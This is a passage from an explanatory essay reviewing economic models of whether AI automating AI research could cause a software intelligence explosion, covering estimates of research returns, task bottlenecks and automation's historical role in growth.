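The extra code is probably also less valuable on average. When code took longer to write, engineers wrote what they needed most. Now they can also do work that was not worth the time before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so they did not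 save four years of research.

More experiments don't guarantee more progress either. A team that tests ten times as many bad ideas will write a lot of code but learn mainly that the ideas were bad. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important.

The number of lines of code has risen mainly because AI made ordinary code easy to produce, and there is no sign that important changes have increased at the same rate. The count could in principle understate progress, since one short change to a training method can matter more than a million lines of supporting software.

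### The apple-picking model

Even without a human bottleneck, gains from AI could stop because agents run out of improvements that they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. Agents can reach only a share λ, the lowest ones, but they pick these more cheaply. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ for duplicated effort in the equation for ideas.) If a company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, and they find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A, then

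share of apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, pick them ten times as fast as people do (r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1).

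| Units of spending | Apples left with agents only | Apples left with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 20 | 60% | 14% |

At 5 units of spending, the agents do as well as the people. When the spending doubles, the people pick many more apples, while the agents find almost nothing new. One agent may therefore match one person for a certain amount of work, but a second agent adds much less than a second person would.

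With these numbers, a company with a large enough budget should spend about 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. That saves about 4 units of human work, but only once. Afterwards, people pick the remaining apples at the same percentage rate as before, until a better AI model can reach higher apples and brings another one-time saving. In the earlier models of bottlenecks, by contrast, automating some tasks permanently speeds up research.

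The two patterns are hard to tell apart because companies release new models so often that separate jumps could look like steady acceleration. The apple-picking model also leaves out AI's help to people and assumes that the tree never changes. A human discovery often creates new details for agents to tune, so people and agents could keep finding work for each other.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent try about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. In two days it found around 20 that helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, two improvements from AI systems each cut training time by about 1%. Muon, a training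 method that people developed during the contest, cut it by 21%. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because Muon came in 2024, when there was more left to improve.

For March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how much human work an agent's improvements could replace before the agent got stuck. They give about a week in their introduction and around a month in a later passage, based on "a very loose reading of the evidence". They don't explain the difference. According to Favaro and Clark, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If the amount of work an agent can replace grows at the same rate, going from a week to a month would take about eight months.

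A related limit applies to parts of a training system. If code for AI chips already runs at half its maximum speed, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. If a training run has two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, reducing one process's use to zero only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress until the parts it can't improve become the main limit.

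### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

If each new model improves the next one by a larger amount, progress can keep accelerating despite these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates whether this is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One unit is a small step, such as the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

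For self-sustaining acceleration, with staff and chips held fixed, they require that

r × (research gain per unit of the index) × (units gained per unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency) > 1

They set r, the returns to research effort, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the relation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. The research gain must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each unit.

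When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 units to the index. If each unit raises research effort by 15%, effort roughly doubles, which is just enough to keep progress from slowing. If each unit raises it by only 9%, effort rises by about half, and progress slows.

The 9% comes from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI did not speed up engineers' work at that time, because they judge that the estimates varied and were not conclusively above zero. If AI now makes research staff four times as productive, the average gain is 9% per unit (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Below the threshold,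 progress would not keep accelerating without more staff or chips, but AI could still have a large effect on research.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The first row of the table shows the original estimate, and each other row changes one number.

| Change | Gain needed per unit | Estimated gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
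| Research inputs grow fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% | 9% |
| AI doubles researchers' output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |

Each of these changes is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may well be growing faster than before. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

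The fourfold figure has other problems too. It describes people's own output, but research also depends on computing power, so total research effort must have risen less. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 units measure the gap to a different model, Opus 4.8. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

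Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per unit is rising, which an average doesn't show, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 units made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the last 8 brought the total to 4 times, each of the later units would have raised productivity by about 14%, almost enough to reach the threshold. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check this.

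They also cite an Anthropic test of research judgement as evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended then compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step, but the test used moments when people had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

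## When do growth models predict an explosion in AI progress?

Most models of an explosion start when AI can do every research task, a point that AI companies have not yet reached. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed why that point matters in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If machines can do all the work of producing ideas, growth can keep speeding up, and under some conditions the equations reach infinity within a finite time. If tasks are complements and people still do some of them, a Baumol effect holds growth back. The effect is named after the economist William Baumol, who pointed out that four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did two centuries ago. As factories became more productive, live music became expensive by comparison. In research, automated tasks would likewise become so cheap that they took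 up little of the budget. Most of the money would go to the tasks that had not improved, and those tasks would limit how fast research could advance.

With full automation, human tasks no longer limit the pace of research. In the simplest models, better software then speeds up progress by supplying more research labour, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows it down.

### The condition for acceleration

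*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates these forces with an imaginary company whose chips can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, but if it takes six, they need three months. Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because there are also twice as many researchers to write them.

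The equation for producing ideas gives the same result in general form. After full automation, research output R is proportional to A, the level of AI technology, because AI that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many copies. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(1−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

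The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Since r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β, this condition is the same as r > 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as AI improves, and if r is 1, it stays constant.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

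| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Days until software is 32 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | about 100 |

Duplicated effort would bring the top and bottom rows closer to the middle one.

Progress fades in the top row, but software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems, which came from better chips and more spending as well as better software. A fading process that starts fast enough can produce more progress than an accelerating one for a while. In another of their examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at today's pace, the second about a year and a half's worth,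 and the third about one year's worth. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether r is above 1, but the amount of progress in the first year also depends heavily on the starting speed.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times the research effort behind it doubled. Eth and Davidson make a quick estimate for algorithms in general. Typical algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

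Erdil and colleagues made more careful estimates for several fields in *Estimating Idea Production*. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The last two rows of the table are overall judgements about AI software, from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

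| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
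| Language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software | – | 0.5 to 2 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges are wide. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The chess and logic programs also used older methods than today's AI, so those two rows are weaker evidence about language models.

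Estimates of research effort are uncertain too. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured it by counting everyone who had published a paper on both computer vision and deep learning. This count misses useful work in neighbouring fields. A count of one company's staff has the same problem, because companies use research published by others.

Eth and Davidson's range depends on two large adjustments. They first raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because the historical data leave out new abilities that don't count as efficiency and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew over the period the data cover but would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Either adjustment could move the estimate across the threshold of 1, and both rest largely on judgement.

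Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming that full automation arrives, the supply of chips then stops growing and nobody deliberately slows research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop alone produces accelerating progress. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other because they draw on much the same data and reasoning, and Forethought cites Eth and Davidson's range.

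### How fast would it be?

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues calculate that it would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast. After 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate for training efficiency, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

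The calculation assumes full automation, no shortage of computing power or data, and an r that stays the same while software becomes several hundred times better. It also uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models set λ at 1 or less because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17 if λ were 1, and about 44 months if λ were 0.5.

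Chan and colleagues start from today's doubling time, but progress would probably start out faster once AI could do all the research, because much more research would be done. If the first doubling took one month, as in Eth and Davidson's example, the wait would shrink from 17 months to less than four.

Davidson and Houlden include the starting pace in their model. They run many simulations, varying the initial speed-up from full automation, r, and how far software can improve. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes progress from chips, although all the gains in the model come from software.

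The limits on software are the most speculative input. One of the researchers estimated them by interviewing people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then asked others to review the results. In a reply to readers, this researcher agreed that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than in the simulations, which should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions. This probably makes the 20% too low, though errors in the other inputs could make it too high or too low.

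### Acceleration without infinity

In the earlier table, the doublings at r = 1.5 become so short that infinitely many fit into about 145 days. Nobody expects AI to become infinitely good, and r would have to fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits. But the equation could describe a long period before that.

Human population growth is an example. According to Forethought, the population took 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, 60 years to double from its level in 1900, and 40 years to double from its level in 1960. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population over most of human history. If that pattern had continued, the population would have become infinite within a finite time. Instead, growth slowed in the late twentieth century.

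Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even in theory, accelerating progress need not reach infinity on a particular date. If dA/dt = A · log(A), for example, the growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every moment. The usual equation leaves out this possibility because it makes the growth rate a power of A. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r are above 1 in the same cases.)

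That equation is a special case, and it would no longer hold with even a little duplicated effort. Ord's more important argument is about what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to build an improved system and put it to work on the next one. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company may have to train a model for months before using it.

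Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI systems would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI systems then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, because factories need that long to make new chips, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed continues to double every six months.

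More generally, if each generation of AI takes some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before a given date, so the level of AI stays finite however much each generation adds. Progress can still accelerate without limit if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If the percentage gain stays the same, progress settles into exponential growth at a much higher rate than today's.

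Ord finds this second path plausible. Progress would accelerate while AI was shortening the generation time, continue at a fast but steady rate once the generation time could not fall further, and then level off. This temporary acceleration would not meet the strict definition of a software intelligence explosion, which requires the growth rate to keep rising, but it could still be extremely dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration then stopped, each year would bring a decade of progress.

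The argument also limits what a company could learn from its own data. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the usual equation, this would be the start of a path to infinity, but the same data also fit growth that accelerates forever and stays finite. An r above 1 over a limited period is some evidence that an explosion is under way, but r may change later. Ord adds that small differences near the threshold lead to very different futures, while measurements of AI progress are rough. This is a serious problem because the estimates of r are close to 1.

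Whether AI progress looks explosive also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, could even become infinite if AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. That AI might still be poor at tasks the test leaves out, such as coming up with original ideas.

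### Many researchers or better ones

Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project all build on the same equation. Tadepalli criticises this equation because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a top one. Estimates of how much labour AI could supply show how important this assumption is.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, though this could be about ten times too high or too low. The calculation assumes that AI has reached expert level and needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Below that level, 20 million copies may write an enormous amount of code but still choose the wrong experiments.

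Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that early AI researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second, so that 10 million of them would equal only a few thousand experts. Better efficiency would soon solve this problem by allowing more copies or more thinking, but it may not help if AI lacks the judgement to recognise a promising research direction at all. Their model avoids this second problem by starting when AI can do every research task, including the ones top researchers do now. The condition r > 1 therefore describes what happens after AI has matched those researchers, and can't be used to estimate how long AI will take to match them.

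Dropping the assumption could also make an explosion stronger once it starts. The derivation of r > 1 treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones, and Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A. But if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, turning mediocre AI researchers into brilliant ones does far more than a proportional increase in their number would. The need for exceptional judgement could then delay an explosion but make it faster afterwards.

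The historical estimates of r have a related problem, because they count every author of a paper equally. If efficiency in a field doubled six times while the number of authors doubled five times, the estimated r is 1.2. But if nearly all the progress came from top researchers, whose number doubled only twice, the relevant r is 3. AI would benefit from that higher return only by supplying more researchers as good as those at the top, because AI copies only as good as the average author would add very little.

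The AI Futures Project partly addresses this in its AI Futures Model, which treats research taste as a separate quantity. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much progress it gets from each. The model multiplies these two numbers to get research output. When a chip shortage limits the number of experiments, more copies of an AI with poor taste add little, but an AI with better taste still speeds up research.

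In this model, improvements in taste can produce an explosion by themselves. Suppose the number of experiments is fixed, and each doubling of A makes the next improvement 1.4 times as hard to find. Progress accelerates if the same doubling makes AI's choices of experiment 1.5 times as valuable, but slows if it makes them only 1.3 times as valuable. More experiments can make up for worse taste, because the model multiplies the two, but the company needs enough chips to run them.

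TasteVal's compute multiplier is close to the measure of taste that such a model needs, but it excludes the choice of problems and any experiment too large for one processor.

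## Does the explosion survive if some tasks stay with people?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI can do all of the research. Until then, the tasks that people still do limit research output, but the limit rises whenever AI learns to do more of them. Tadepalli works out how quickly people's share of the tasks must shrink for AI progress to keep accelerating, with chips and human staff held fixed, and finds that the share never has to reach zero.

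### Two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, a rise in A, the level of AI technology, helps research in two ways. It makes AI more efficient, so the same chips supply more labour for the tasks AI can already do. This supply grows in proportion to A^η. It also makes AI more capable, so AI can do a larger share of tasks, α. The share left to people, 1 − α, is proportional to A^(−μ).

Over the long run, the scarcer kind of labour determines how fast research output grows. If AI labour is scarce, output grows like A^η. If human labour is scarce, output grows like the ceiling, which rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if both of these numbers are above 1:

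r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency returns) and the ceiling doubles r_C times (the capability returns). The efficiency returns are the r of the earlier models, applied to the cost of running AI.

If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.61, r_C is above 1 when each doubling of A removes more than 24% of the tasks that people still do. At a company where people do 10% of the tasks, their share could fall to 7.6%, then 5.8%, without ever reaching zero. If σ were 0, each doubling would have to remove more than half of the remaining tasks.

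High returns to AI efficiency cannot make up for low returns to learning new tasks, or vice versa. If AI becomes much more efficient but learns few new tasks, the tasks left to people cap research output. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, output can't exceed what the human staff and a fixed amount of AI labour could do together. In either case, progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

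Both conditions concern the long run. If one of them fails, progress may still accelerate for some time before it slows.

### Estimating the two returns

Nobody can observe A directly, but researchers can estimate both returns as ratios of growth rates. They estimate r_E by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A trained model is more efficient if it needs less computing power to do a given task.

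Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which differ more than tenfold. In one, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. In another, researchers retrained old model designs with and without later innovations, and found gains of only about 9% a year that did not depend on the scale of training. The weighted average of all four is 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithmic growth rates, where doubling every year would be 0.69, this gives

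r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

With the price estimate alone, r_E would be 1.36, and with the retraining estimate alone it would be about 0.1.

To calculate r_C, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share of research is shrinking, but there is no public record of when AI learned each research task. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human share is then the fraction of all working time that goes into tasks longer than the horizon.

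Tadepalli estimates that fraction by fitting a Pareto distribution to the longer tasks in METR's test set. The share of working time in tasks longer than T hours is then proportional to T^(−k). The fitted k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon gives AI 60% of the work that people still do. In METR's set, tasks longer than 4 hours take up 74% of the working time, so AI with a 4-hour horizon would leave people 74% of the work. With an 8-hour horizon it would leave them 30%, with 16 hours 12%, and with 128 hours (about three working weeks) less than 1%.

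The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training, which a software intelligence explosion could not draw on. With σ at 0.61,

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

So each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold, and efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

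Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which means an explosion. Only the capability returns were high enough in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect a small and patchy set of studies. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of any other input.

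### Is a long task a hard task?

If the r_C estimate of 3.45 is right, AI is taking over human tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, which would count against the claim that top researchers limit AI progress. But the estimate uses the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, and what people say about research taste suggests that the two can be very different.

Suppose a research director spends an afternoon choosing between two designs for the next large AI system. The director is right 60% of the time, and an ordinary researcher would be right 30% of the time. The model measures difficulty by length, so it treats this four-hour task as work that AI mastered long ago. It also weights tasks by the hours they take. If such decisions use 1% of the staff's time, they make up 1% of research, even if a bad decision wastes the other 99%.

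METR's tasks also provide little evidence about exceptional ability, because of how METR chose and timed them. The people who set the times had about five years of relevant experience on average. Tadepalli leaves out tasks that none of them completed, which would probably include any task that only a top researcher could do. Most of the tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined goal. Only 15 of the tasks used to fit the curve took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so applying the curve to projects that take months is extrapolation.

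A task's length is still some guide to its difficulty. A long task usually requires many small decisions, and an agent that makes them badly won't finish. In TasteVal, models' skill at choosing experiments has recently grown about as fast as their time horizons, though the problems had a clear score.

Anthropic's ratings of its own research allow a rough check of the fitted curve. If the best models now have a horizon of 16 hours, people still do 12% of the work by that curve. In Anthropic's ratings for August 2026, the human share was less than 10% if a task counts as automated when AI does large parts of it, but 74% if AI must do most of it with only high-level supervision. On the stricter definition, the human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months. If that pace continued and software accounted for 46% of it, r_C would be about 0.96, just below the threshold. This shows that the figure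 of 3.45 depends heavily on what counts as automated. It doesn't show that the capability condition fails, because the ratings cover only five months at one company and the pace may well be increasing.

The model may also understate what AI could do. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. The calculation therefore leaves out the possibility of an explosion that comes mainly from superhuman research taste.

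### If the last tasks take much longer

The Pareto curve implies that every doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. If the last tasks need exceptional judgement, AI may take them over much more slowly, which would lower r_C in the same proportion. In Tadepalli's baseline, better software alone shrinks the human share by about 69% a year. With research effort growing at its recent pace, the capability condition requires the share to shrink by a little under 30% a year. If AI took over the last tasks four times as slowly, r_C would fall to 0.86, and progress would eventually slow down however efficient AI became.

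The estimate also assumes that all researchers can move to whatever tasks remain. If each researcher can do only their current tasks, the exponent in the ceiling changes from 1/(1−σ) to σ/(1−σ), which multiplies r_C by σ. The table shows both changes for several values of σ, with Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged.

| σ | r_C at the baseline pace | Last tasks automated four times more slowly | Staff cannot switch tasks |
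|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0 |

When AI learns tasks at the baseline pace, scarce expertise prevents an explosion only if the tasks are also strong complements. A large slowdown in learning the last, hardest tasks prevents an explosion in every row. The pace at which AI learns these tasks therefore matters more than the number of people who can do them.

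If some tasks stay with people forever, r_C eventually falls to zero, and no explosion in the strict sense is possible. The gains before that point could still be large. Suppose people always keep 2% of the tasks and σ is 0.3. If the whole staff can move to those tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity to about 270 times that of the staff alone. If only the 2% of staff who do those tasks now can do them, it raises capacity to about five times. The shortage of experts therefore cuts research capacity by a factor of about 50, even though neither case leads to an explosion.

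### Feedback through the whole economy

Tadepalli considers only research inside an AI company. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors, including AI software, computer hardware and the production of ordinary goods. Progress in one sector can speed up research in another, which creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better chips allow more AI researchers to run, and those researchers may help design better chips. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips, which raise output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

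*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same team's summary for general readers, reports that AI would need to take over only 13% of tasks in every sector to cause explosive growth, and 8% to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

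The 13% threshold depends on setting σ to 1. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks and people's work on the rest stays the same. With σ at 1, every doubling of the AI's work raises output by about 9%. With σ at 0.5, the first doubling raises output by 7%, and further doublings can never bring the total gain above 15%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI.

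In their best-known result, a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks and, like Eth and Davidson's model, starts only once AI has replaced everyone in software research.

When Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their model, explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Otherwise, each addition of AI labour has less effect than the one before, and the extra growth fades. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, although the two models cover different parts of the economy. Davidson and colleagues claim only that explosive growth is possible, and add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

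### What automation did in the past

Jones and Tonetti reach a much slower forecast by starting from American economic history. They first ask how much of past growth came from automation. For this they use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. In their model, its growth rate is

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

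In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year. Capital received about 35% of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that share by that gap gives at least about 1.3 percentage points a year, so the faster improvement of machines accounts for essentially all of the growth.

A business gains nothing at first from automating a task, because it switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. It gains later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much. The tasks still done by people would have held back output through the Baumol effect.

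These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, automation accounted for about half of past growth.

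### Infinite software and a 2% gain

Charles Jones often illustrates weak links with a thought experiment in which software becomes infinitely abundant overnight. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and Jones concludes that the country would become only about 2% richer. If s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks in question, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti also apply this formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP.

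| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The 2% figure is correct for the question Jones asks, but it assumes that software keeps doing only what it does today. A software intelligence explosion would produce AI that takes over other work and discovers new things, and the formula includes neither. The share s is also much larger inside an AI company than in the economy as a whole. If AI eliminated 40% of a company's research costs and σ were 0.5, research output would rise by 67%.

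### Slow and fast paths

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation and new ideas reinforce each other. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for research. The resulting ideas improve machines and make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They set σ at 0.3 and consider two cases.

In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether people eventually keep 3% of the tasks or none makes little difference for the next 75 years.

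In the other scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the rate was about 4%. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Growth in this scenario starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual growth rate, so the scenario describes a different economy and does not forecast what AI will do to today's.

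The difference between the two cases comes down to a condition much like Tadepalli's. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is above 1:

(human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of GDP

With human improvement at 0.5% a year and GDP growth at 3%, the ratio is about 1 in the historical case and about 2 in the computer case. As in Tadepalli's model, a lower σ makes an explosion less likely and faster automation makes it more likely. In the computer case, growth explodes even if the human share approaches zero but never reaches it.

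The models therefore differ mainly in the pace of automation. At 1.7% a year, the remaining human tasks halve in about 41 years, and at 4% in about 17. In Tadepalli's baseline, better software alone halves them in about seven months. Some of this difference is reasonable, because Tadepalli considers only AI research, while Jones and Tonetti include nursing and electrical work. But a gap this large matters far more than whether σ is 0.3 or 0.61.

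### Is the assumed pace too slow?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects mainly to the pace of automation. In the version of his forecasts that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because general-purpose robots could do most human work from around 2030. Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress in general-purpose AI, so they could hardly show a change in the trend. Once people no longer do the slowest tasks, their slow improvement can't hold growth back, although a shortage of something else, such as energy, still could.

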